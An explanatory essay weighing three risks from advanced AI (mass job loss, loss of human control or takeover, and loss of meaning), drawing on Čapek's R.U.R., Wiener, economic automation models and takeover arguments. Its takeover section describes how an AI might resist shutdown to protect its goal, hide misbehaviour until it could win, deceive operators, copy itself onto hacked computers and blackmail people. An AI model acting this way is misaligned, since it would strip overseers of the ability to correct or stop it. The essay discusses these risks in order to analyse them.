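# Job loss, AI takeover or the loss of human meaning: which is the main risk from advanced AI, and how the three relate

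## Three fears about AI and what "main risk" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do tasks that used to require a human mind, such as writing, translating, diagnosing or planning. Advanced AI means systems that match or outdo people at most of these tasks. People who worry about it mostly fear one of three outcomes: machines do the work people now do for a living, machines escape human control, or human art and effort become pointless. A person can have any one of these fears and find the other two far-fetched.

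In late 2026, the strongest AI systems write software, solve hard problems in mathematics, and produce prose, pictures and music on request. Many also work as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. The best agents can finish computer work that would take a skilled person hours. They still fail in ways that are hard to predict, and people still set most of their goals.

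### The three fears

Labour displacement happens when machines do work that employers used to pay people for, so that jobs, hours or wages fall. For example, a dental practice with two receptionists might buy a system that answers the phone, books appointments and chases unpaid bills for a tenth of one salary, and keep only one receptionist for the patients who walk in. If the other receptionist finds similar work nearby, the harm lasts a few months. The fear is that every nearby office will have bought the same system. Economists track this with the labour share, the part of a country's income that goes to people for their work rather than to the owners of capital (machines, buildings, software). If a country's income rises by half, from 100 to 150, while total pay falls by a quarter, from 60 to 45, the labour share drops from 60 to 30 per cent.

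The fear about control starts from misalignment. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers or users want. Suppose a housing association tells an AI agent to reduce the number of open repair requests, and the agent closes them without sending a plumber. The agent is misaligned, but the association can notice the problem and correct the instruction or switch the agent off. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that matter. It can happen slowly, as institutions come to depend on systems that nobody dares to switch off, or suddenly, in a takeover, when AI systems actively seize power from people. Power concentration is a different danger that does not require misalignment, because it arises when an AI system faithfully obeys a few people against everyone else.

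Loss of meaning would leave people safe and well fed. For example, a man might have written a song for every birthday in his family for thirty years, and now AI can give his niece a better one in ten seconds. He never earned money from his songs, and no machine has disobeyed anyone, but he may have lost his reason to write the next one. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey of the dangers of AI, Grey and Segerie (2025) call this kind of outcome an "ikigai risk", after the Japanese word for a purpose in life. They mention that people could set artificial limits that keep human effort relevant, or find new purposes in working with AI. They also doubt whether a deliberately preserved purpose would satisfy anyone.

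### One play and two warnings

The three fears are older than the electronic computer and arose at different times. In the 1810s the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines that threatened their living, and later in the century the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines might come to control mankind. The Czech writer Karel Čapek combined all three fears in his play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (English version 1923), which he wrote in 1920 and which opened in Prague the next year. Its word "robot" comes from *robota*, the forced labour of serfs, as the technology analyst John Jordan explains in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*.

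Čapek's robots are artificial people made of something like flesh, and the factory's business manager sells them on price. A robot costs 150 dollars, down from 10,000 fifteen years earlier, and its labour costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, including food. One robot replaces two and a half workmen, and any factory that doesn't buy them will go under. When the builder Alquist objects that workers all over the world will be unemployed, the general manager, Domin, agrees, but adds that within ten years goods will be practically free and people will have nothing to do except perfect themselves.

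Ten years later, American workers have smashed robots, and people have given the robots firearms to use against the workers. Governments have turned robots into soldiers. Births have stopped, and the factory's head of research explains that people are becoming superfluous because there are so many robots. Universities petition for fewer robots, but the shareholders refuse, the governments want larger armies and the manufacturers keep ordering more. Then the robots revolt and kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

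The play gives two explanations for why no children are being born, and each expresses a different fear. The research head blames competition from robots, which do everything, so nobody needs people. This is the fear of job loss carried to its end. In David Wyllie's translation, Alquist says that nobody has to work or suffer any longer and that this paradise is a curse, which is the fear of losing meaning. Neither explanation depends on the robots' revolt, because humanity in the play is doomed before it begins, as Jordan points out. Čapek complained that critics paid too much attention to the machines. He was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, an online guide to the play.

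Thirty years after Čapek wrote the play, the mathematician Norbert Wiener turned the economic part of the story into an argument. Wiener had coined the name cybernetics for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) wrote that the automatic machine is "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", whatever it may or may not feel, and that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its terms. He concluded that this would cause unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke", and that an industrialist could still take a quick profit and get out before the crash reached him. The forecast was wrong for the decades that followed, since the rich countries had low unemployment through most of the 1950s and 1960s. But the mechanism may still be right. Where a machine can do the whole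 of a job, its cost limits what an employer will pay a person to do it. Wiener may have overestimated how many jobs the machines of his day could do.

Wiener (1960) returned to the subject of slavery in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, this time from the master's side. A master wants his slave to be both clever and obedient, and Wiener argued that these wishes conflict: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have run the affairs of their duller Roman owners. As evidence from machines, he cited a checkers program that learned from its own games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction.

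Wiener's first argument about control is that a machine may act so fast that its operators understand what it is doing only after the damage is done. Being able to switch it off doesn't help if they lack the information to act in time. Speed would matter less if the machine had the right goal, but his second argument is that the goal its makers gave it may not match the one they had in mind. He imagined a bottle factory set to maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier, and a machine trained on war games that wins on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

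This history is not enough to show that the three fears have a common origin. A playwright can choose to make three disasters coincide, and Wiener's two warnings rest on separate premises. His warning about wages assumes only that the machine is cheap, so it would hold even if the machine always obeyed. He also warned about losing control of a machine that learns and outpaces its owner, which could happen even if the machine cost more than any worker.

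### Five senses of "main"

Two people who disagree about whether job loss or takeover is the main risk may agree on every fact, because "main" can mean most likely, worst if it happens, soonest, hardest to reverse, or most worth working on. A student choosing a trade cares about which threats are likely and soon. A government that expects to get a second chance at most problems has reason to look first for the ones it would have only one chance to get right.

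Grey and Segerie sort risks by severity, which depends largely on reversibility. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and civilisation can recover, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential. Mass unemployment is one of their examples of a catastrophic risk, and permanent disempowerment by advanced systems is one of their examples of an existential risk. Their scheme does not show which is more probable.

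In the last sense, the main risk is the one most worth working on. A threat's expected harm is the chance that it happens multiplied by the harm it would do. The value of extra effort is that expected harm multiplied by the share the effort would remove. A terrible threat that nobody knows how to reduce can therefore rank below a milder one with a known remedy.

The figures below are invented to show how this works. None of them is an estimate.

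| Invented figures | Mass job loss | Loss of control | Loss of meaning | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 30 years | 50% | 5% | 60% | Loss of meaning |
| Harm in the first 50 years, in points | 40 | 1,000 | 15 | Loss of control |
| Years until it begins, if it comes | 5 | 15 | 10 | Mass job loss |
| Years needed to undo it | 20 | Never undone | 60 | Loss of control |
| Expected harm (chance × harm) | 20 | 50 | 9 | Loss of control |
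| Share of that harm an extra billion dollars removes | 25% | 4% | 10% | Mass job loss |
| Points of harm the billion removes | 5 | 2 | 0.9 | Mass job loss |

The chances add up to more than 100 per cent because the threats can occur together. Each of the three ranks first on some measure. Loss of control has the largest expected harm, but reducing it is not the best use of the next billion. Small changes in the estimates can change the order. If the chance of losing control were 2 per cent, its expected harm would only equal that of job loss. If the billion removed 10 per cent of the control risk instead of 4 per cent, the two would be equally good uses of the money.

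The time horizon matters even more than these. In the example, loss of control does 20 points of harm a year and never ends, so over 500 years it does 10,000 points of harm, or 500 in expectation. Spending the same billion on it then removes 20 points of expected harm, four times what it removes from job loss. People who share every belief about AI can therefore still disagree about which risk is the main one, because they give different weight to the distant future.

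### How three threats can be related

Ranking the threats treats them as separate, but they may not be. Two threats could be related in four ways, and the relation may differ between pairs.

The threats have a common cause if removing one factor would lessen all of them. Damp in a wall, for example, causes mould, peeling paint and a cough, and drying the wall helps with each. The threats form a chain if one leads to the next. For example, firms might replace their junior staff with machines and find twenty years later that nobody is left who can check the machines' work.

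Job loss and loss of control can overlap simply because of how control is defined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. A typist who wants to earn a living by typing but no longer can has already lost some control. Job loss then counts as a form of loss of control, and a pollster who asked about both would count one event twice. The thesis of gradual disempowerment, on which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, is close to the border between the two. Chin and colleagues have good reason to define control broadly, because they want to know whether people can still get the things they care about, such as food. But a narrower definition, control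 over the AI systems themselves, is more useful for comparing the three fears because it leaves open whether they are connected.

Threats are independent if removing the source of one leaves the others unchanged. If these three are independent, a society that wants to eliminate them all needs a separate remedy for each.

To test whether a factor is a common cause, one asks whether all three threats would lessen without it. AI itself passes trivially, so the factor has to be something narrower that people could remove while keeping AI. But if the threats form a chain, in which one leads to the next, whatever causes the first also passes, because the later ones would not follow without it. To tell a chain from a common cause, one has to leave the factor in place and block only the first threat. For example, a law might keep everybody in paid work while machine labour stays cheap. If the dangers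 to control and to meaning then recede, job loss was contributing to them and the relation is a chain. If they stay as they were, cheap labour contributes to them in ways that don't depend on job loss.

Čapek's play is a convenient test case because its besieged managers quarrel in the third act over who is to blame. The research head, Dr. Gall, confesses that he secretly made a few hundred robots more like human beings. Without his tampering there might have been no revolt, but the workers would still have lost their jobs and the births would still have stopped, so it is not a common cause. Teaching robots to fight fails the test for the same reason. The business manager dismisses Gall's confession because Gall altered only one robot in a million. He blames the sheer number of robots, which he attributes to demand. Demand passes the test, because with little demand for cheap labour, factories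 would have kept their workmen, robots would never have outnumbered people a thousand to one, and people would still have had things to do.

Alquist blames the shareholders and their dividends, but the test gives no clear result here. Governments and manufacturers were also demanding robots, and Domin swears that he never worked an hour for the dividends and wanted to free mankind from toil. He might have made just as many robots in a factory without shareholders.

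## The case that cheap machine labour is the main risk

In Čapek's play, the demand for cheap labour leads to a revolt that destroys the humans, but the same demand could do harm without a revolt. People who rank job loss first usually mean that it is the most likely of the three threats and will arrive first. Their argument starts from the example of one employer and one hour of work.

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour, and a machine can do an hour of her work for $40, counting chips, electricity, licence fees and the time someone spends checking the results. Her employer has no reason to replace her. When the cost falls to $20, she can keep the job only by accepting $20 or less. She will probably look elsewhere, and if another firm pays $28 for work machines can't do, she loses $2 an hour and perhaps a few weeks' pay. When the cost falls to $2, her old work is worth at most $80 for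 a forty-hour week, which doesn't cover rent and food in any rich country. A $15 minimum wage would not help, because then nobody would hire her as a bookkeeper.

The wage for a piece of work therefore can't stay above the price of having a machine do it, although contracts, liability rules and habit can delay the fall. A worker can escape this ceiling as long as she can do other work that machines can't. The ceiling also depends on the price employers pay for the machine. If machines are scarce and employers have to outbid one another, that price can stay far above $2, however little the machine costs to run.

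Researchers disagree about where that price is heading. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, has proposed an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below it the agent is cheaper, and above it the person is. The philosopher Toby Ord warned that agents might be doing longer tasks only because their users spend more and more on them, and he found moderate evidence for this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* An analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, instead found that the length of task agents can do still doubles about every three months even when they may spend only a thirty-second of what a person would cost, which is less than a dollar of the bookkeeper's $30. If that result holds outside the kinds of task METR uses, a job could quickly go from safe to nearly worthless.

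### Why earlier machines raised wages

Suppose a surveyor spends half her week measuring and half writing reports, and sells ten reports a week at $150 each. A machine then takes over the measuring for $100 a week. She now writes twenty reports a week, the price drops to $100, and after paying for the machine she makes $1,900 instead of $1,500. Economists call the loss of her measuring work the displacement effect, and the increase in the value of her writing the productivity effect. If the machine could also write the reports for $5 each, she would have no remaining task to move to.

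People have also found new kinds of work. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of labour markets in developing countries, cites research showing that most American workers are now in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But the gains did not reach everyone. The study also cites an estimate that one more industrial robot per thousand American workers lowered wages by 0.42 per cent and the employed share of the population by 0.2 percentage points.

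A fall in labour's share of national income is not enough to show that workers are losing. If income doubles from 100 to 200 while the labour share drops from 60 to 45 per cent, total pay still rises from 60 to 90. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, attribute 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. They estimate that the share in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is still above the level at which wages would be highest, so further automation should raise wages.

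This is the best evidence against the pessimists, but it comes from machines that only partly replaced people. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI lowers labour's share of income once that elasticity exceeds 1, but lowers wages only once it exceeds about 3. Between those values, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of total income. A machine that can do everything a person does is a perfect substitute, which makes the elasticity infinite.

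### Two models of full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modelled the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can. They break work into elementary tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading a facial expression, and rank them by how much computing power they require. In the model, machines can do every task below a rising threshold, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, so more of one is worth little without more of the others, just as a restaurant gains little from extra cooks without extra dishwashers.

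The wage is higher than the return on a unit of capital as long as capital per worker exceeds the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks. Once automation pushes the ratio above that level, there are too few unautomated tasks to employ everyone. Some people then have to work on tasks that machines also do, and competition brings everyone's wage down to the return on a unit of capital. The figures below come from putting ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.5 into Korinek and Suh's equations. Output and the wage both start at 1.

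| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The wage peaks when machines do about 70 per cent of tasks, and by 90 per cent it has lost three-quarters of its peak value. Someone who saw only the rise would conclude that automation is good for wages. At full automation the wage is back at its starting level of 1, rather than at zero, because the model assumes that people and machines are equally productive at any task both can do.

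Automation also makes machines more profitable, however, so investors build more of them, and the extra capital per worker makes the remaining human tasks more valuable again. Wages depend on whether automation outpaces this investment. With the parameter values Korinek and Suh use, if the supply of human-only tasks never runs out, wages grow for ever as long as machines take over less than about 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. They grow fastest at about 9 per cent. But if there is a hardest task that a human brain can do, machines can eventually do it too, and wages collapse however much people save.

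In the simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years end. Where it takes five years, they collapse after about three. Both periods come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts. In another simulation, AI takes over many tasks at once but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around year nine, when investment has caught up. Wages can also recover after full automation if AI speeds up research enough to raise everyone's productivity.

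Other models of automation give milder results. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data make machines more productive. If tasks are complements, the productivity and displacement effects cancel out in the long run, so wages stagnate. If tasks can easily replace one another, automation may stop before it reaches every task, and wages keep growing.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI will be able to do any work given enough computing power ("compute"), and that compute will grow without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without it, and supplementary if it can. Food and energy production are probably bottlenecks, while crafts, hospitality and design are probably supplementary. In his model, machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. The hourly wage for this work settles at the value of the compute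 needed to replace an hour of human labour. If that compute rents for $12, the worker earns $12, even when the economy is a hundred times larger.

Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's argument that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough to replace. This is more reassuring about jobs than about pay. People keep this supplementary work only while they do it for less than the compute would cost, so that cost limits their wages too.

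As computing power grows and wages don't, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and all the world's computers at 10^21. Even on the low figure, all human brains combined have tens of thousands of times more computing power than all computers. But he cites an estimate that computers could reach 10^54 operations per second in the long run, which would make the human contribution negligible.

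He also argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer than they were before AGI. A group of them could always separate from the rest of the economy and produce things the old way, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least what they would make there. His proof compares the AGI world with one that has no compute, so wages could still rise during the transition and then fall. If compute is plentiful and the pace of automation depends on new algorithms, pay for a skill drops suddenly when machines can do the last task it is useful for. Restrepo, who discloses that he sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, calls this kind of transition "jagged, uncertain, and risky".

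### How low wages could fall

The workers behind the wall would have to compete with the owners of machines for land and energy. Restrepo concedes that his guarantee fails if resources other than labour are scarce, though he expects AGI to expand their supply. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks this scarcity will matter more than Restrepo does. Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth on limited farmland kept wages near the minimum that people could live on. When wages fell below that minimum, workers starved, and the shortage of labour pushed wages back up. If machines can replace people entirely, the minimum depends instead on the cost of powering a machine, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

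New technology could hold wages up for a long time, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, but Barnett argues that it can't do so for ever, because productivity growth of even 1 per cent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Korinek and Suh found a similar effect much sooner when they added a resource in fixed supply, earning a tenth of national income, to their mildest scenario, in which wages otherwise rise for ever. In their model, wages then peaked after about 10 years, and labour was no longer scarce after 25.

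Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. His argument makes the fall plausible in the very long run, but he gives no calculation for the 20-year figure. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

### Why this threat might come first

Like Wiener's warning about wages, this argument holds even if machines always obey, so someone who thinks takeover is science fiction can still accept all of it. The incentives to replace workers also already exist. A firm gains at once when it cuts its wage bill, and the major AI companies say they aim to build a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", a definition quoted in TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*

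Firms might automate even when doing so hurts them as a group. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains that workers are also customers, and a firm that lays some off bears only a fraction of the lost sales. Suppose ten firms share a market equally, and each can save $10,000 by replacing a team, but the lost sales reduce the ten firms' combined profit by $15,000. The first firm to do it bears $1,500 of that loss and comes out $8,500 ahead. Once all ten have done it, each has saved $10,000 but lost $15,000, leaving it $5,000 worse off than if none had. This can happen without any manager being greedy or foolish, and more competition makes it worse.

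The trap arises only if displaced workers end up earning less. If they move to better-paid jobs, their extra spending benefits every firm, and firms automate too little. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites evidence that workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. The size of the trap also depends on how much of the money saved by automating the owners spend or invest.

Most people live mainly on wages, so a fall in wages would affect more households than a fall in share prices. Wages could begin to fall well before full automation. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, national income is 32 per cent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, while wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 per cent lower. Wages in other occupations grow faster than they would without AI, so even this scenario is far from a general collapse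 in wages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes economists' disagreement largely to their different assumptions about whether AI will do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people. The case for ranking job loss first is therefore much stronger for someone who expects AGI soon.

### Objections that need machine labour to stay scarce

Many economists reply that people will have work even if machines are better at everything, because of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less to do that task than other producers would. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) illustrates this with a fixed amount of compute that can produce $1,000 of value in an hour by seeing a patient or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 in the same hour. Although the AI is five times better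 at medicine, the best arrangement is for it to do the engineering and the human to see the patient, which yields $2,200 in total.

The example works because there is only one unit of compute. In an hour, the doctor does a fifth of the medical work that unit does, so her hour can't be worth more than a fifth of the unit's price. At $2,000 a unit that limit is $400, well above the $200 she produces. If manufacturers make so many chips that a unit rents for $100, the limit drops to $20, and at $10 it drops to $2. She may still have a comparative advantage in medicine at all these prices, but that determines which job she does and doesn't guarantee any minimum pay.

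Smith anticipates this objection and replies that the richer AI makes society, the more people will want from it, so using AI for low-value work will always mean giving up something better. That would be true if demand for compute always exceeded supply, but in Restrepo's model it doesn't. As compute accumulates, the value of one more unit falls towards a constant, and wages stop growing with the economy. People and machines also stop specialising in different tasks. If only people did some essential task, their fixed number would hold back the rest of the economy, so it becomes worthwhile to use machines for that task too.

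When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* about two years later, he stressed that his claim had been conditional. People keep well-paid jobs if machines face a limit that people don't. Chip-making may be such a limit, since the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years. Energy isn't one, because people need it too. Horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things, but cars made better use of the land and care that horses needed. Smith therefore supports laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy, so his optimism partly depends on a policy that governments haven't adopted.

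New kinds of work have roughly offset the tasks that machines took over in the past, as *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) notes, and they could make a large difference again. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share settles at about 40 per cent if no new tasks appear and about 60 per cent if they balance the lost ones. But these figures depend on people getting the new tasks. Korinek and Suh point out that a new job is usually a new combination of old abilities. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems, involves deciding what one wants, writing a draft, reading the result and judging whether to try again. If machines can already do each of these, they can do the new job as soon as it appears. People would get it only if compute had more valuable uses elsewhere, which again assumes that machines are scarce.

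### Objections that survive abundance

Some customers want a person to do the work even when a machine is cheaper. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as priest, judge and lawmaker, which society may reserve for humans even when machines could do them. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep rising even after full automation is technically possible. Cheap machines may even help these workers by making their customers richer. Smith imagines people with enormous incomes readily paying $300 for a haircut.

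But there may not be enough such work for billions of people, and customers may not keep wanting it. Restrepo asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacks the human touch. Korinek and Suh raise the same doubt about human judges if machines prove fairer. The preference for humans is probably more secure where the human is the point of the service, as in a live concert, than where people mainly want the result. A government could reserve more jobs for humans by law, but the lost output would grow over time. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, a planner who slows automation to maximise wage growth gives up little output at first, but eventually almost all the output that full automation would have brought.

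Redistribution doesn't require wages to stay high. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse but most people to become much richer through investments and government payments. Their example is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce and citizens receive generous pensions. They calculate that if automation raised American output and tax revenue tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. They also observe that public social spending in developed countries has grown from under 10 per cent of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent. They wrote this for Mechanize, a company whose stated aim is to bring about full automation as soon as possible, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on their motives. Restrepo also mentions a universal income,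 or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out its returns.

Abundance strengthens this reply, since there is more to share. If transfers arrive on time, a wage collapse changes where people's money comes from, and the remaining harm is the loss of whatever else work gave them. Without timely transfers, households with no savings are in trouble within weeks. The danger therefore depends on whether governments will tax the owners of machines once workers have less bargaining power.

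Qatar is also an awkward model because its wealth goes to Qatari citizens. Barnett and his co-authors call the risk of destitution quite small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies". A call-centre worker in Manila whose job moves to a data centre in Texas has no vote in the United States, which taxes the data centre.

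## The case that AI taking control is the main risk

Taxing the owners of machines helps displaced workers only if those owners can still direct the machines. People who think loss of control is the main risk believe owners may lose that ability. Most of them have in mind a takeover rather than a slow loss of control.

### What the films get right

Many people know the idea from films. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear weapons, and the computer links up with its Soviet counterpart and uses the missiles to make both countries obey. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence network judges all people to be a threat, starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with robots that look human. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines have already taken control, and they farm people for energy and keep their minds in a simulated world.

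The serious argument that AI could take control doesn't require AI systems to hate people. Carlsmith (2021) explains in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a system might harm people simply because they threaten its objectives or compete with it for resources. The argument doesn't require consciousness either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines deception and other dangerous abilities by a system's outputs and their effects, so a system could deceive its operators without experiencing anything. Nor would a system need a humanoid body if it could hire people over the internet.

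*Colossus* comes closest to the argument. The computer has no body and bears no grudge. Its makers built it to prevent war, and it does so by a method they never wanted. But *Colossus* shows an open contest between people and machine, and a real takeover might not include one, because a system that could foresee losing would have reason to behave well until it could win.

### The argument step by step

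The argument has a strong form and a cautious one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has studied the problem for two decades. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, will kill everyone on Earth if anyone builds it with anything like present methods. Bengio and colleagues, who had guidance from over 100 experts, say only that the likelihood of AI taking control is uncertain and the harm could be extreme.

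Both start from how developers build modern AI. Developers take a network with billions of adjustable numbers, score its output, and let an automatic procedure change the numbers until the scores rise. Nobody writes a goal into the system, and several different goals can earn the same scores. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Going to the coin and going to the spot had earned the same scores during training, so the researchers could not tell from the scores which one the agent had learned. In another experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing the people who rated them, but no better at answering correctly.

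Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and one result was a taste for sugar, which people now satisfy with sweeteners that contain almost no energy. They expect a superintelligence to end up wanting things just as far from what its developers intended. Carlsmith is less sure. He thinks training hard against visible misbehaviour might help a lot, but he also thinks penalising a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people can detect.

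The next claim is that most goals, even those that are not dangerous in themselves, give a system a reason to gain power and to avoid being switched off. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep hospital waiting lists as short as possible for the next thirty years. If the health ministry switches it off, the lists may grow, so the agent has a reason to prevent the shutdown even if it places no value on its own existence. Money, computing power and influence over the ministry would also help, and would help just as much if the goal were to make the lists longer. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the way very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

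This claim is much weaker for modest goals. An agent that has to book a flight by Friday gains little from owning a data centre, and trying to seize one would probably get it switched off before it booked the flight. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will gain great power, but he guesses that they won't seek it insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

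To take control, an AI system must be able to gain power as well as seek it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would be able to, and they use chess to explain why. Nobody can predict the moves the best chess program will use to beat a grandmaster, but anyone can predict that it will win. Carlsmith lists some ways a system could gain power, such as copying itself onto rented or hacked computers, earning or stealing money, paying or blackmailing people, and taking over automated factories and weapons. Many AI systems could also hold power without any one of them being in charge, just as humans have power over chimpanzees even though no single person or institution rules the world.

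Carlsmith also lists obstacles to an AI takeover: chip factories cost billions of dollars, experiments take time, and the defenders will have AI systems of their own. A system that outperforms the best individual engineer may still lose to a well-equipped organisation. Chess leaves out some of these obstacles, since both players start with equal pieces and can see the whole board.

The last claim is that nobody could reverse an AI takeover. Unlike radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist, a misaligned system in power would try to stop people from removing it. For example, it might leave so many copies of itself around the world that people could remove them only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers can't make such a system safe in the usual way, by learning from failures. Developers can test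 their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and the methods then have to work the first time on a system that is strong enough.

Bengio and colleagues say that loss of control requires a system with the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that AI systems had shown early signs of the relevant abilities, mostly in laboratories, but not enough to escape control. The opportunity depends on choices people make, such as whether an agent may open accounts, move money or run code on a power company's network. People have more chances to prevent a takeover if a system's power depends on these choices. Yudkowsky and Soares think the choices hardly matter, because they expect a superintelligence to get around any restriction its owners impose. This disagreement is a large part of the difference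 between the two forms of the argument.

### Putting a number on it

Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the risk by breaking it into six premises about the world by 2070. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
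|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best people at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power against their makers' wishes than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
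| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result was about 5 per cent, but Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He never put much trust in the exact figure. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

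The table shows where people disagree more clearly than a single number could. Someone who thinks progress since 2021 has confirmed the premises in the top two rows can set both to 100 per cent, which raises the result to about 10 per cent even if they are no more worried about alignment. Someone who gives every premise 90 per cent gets 53 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares would rate almost every premise as close to certain for a superintelligence built with present methods.

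Multiplying the probabilities of the premises can give an estimate that is too low or too high. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the total. Yudkowsky has called this the multiple stage fallacy. The product also leaves out takeovers that don't fit all six premises, such as one by a system somebody built out of curiosity. Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. But he also noted that most of the people he talks to about AI risk are worried about it, and that such specific pictures of the future usually turn out to be wrong.

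In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk have no proper basis. An insurer can count past car crashes and a poker player can calculate the odds, but nobody has a record of past AI takeovers or a precise model of one. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress, points out that the same is largely true of nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a less speculative risk. Governments prepare for nuclear war even though forecasters disagree about how likely it is. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 per cent or more.

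The reply shows that a risk can deserve attention before anyone can measure it. But it doesn't make the 5 per cent estimate more reliable, so a ranking that depends on whether the true figure is 1 or 10 per cent is poorly supported.

### Why it might still rank first

By Carlsmith's original estimate, this catastrophe probably won't happen by 2070, but the reason to rank it first is that it would be permanent. A government that handles a collapse in wages badly can raise taxes the next year, and voters can replace it if it doesn't, whereas people would have no way to reverse a takeover.

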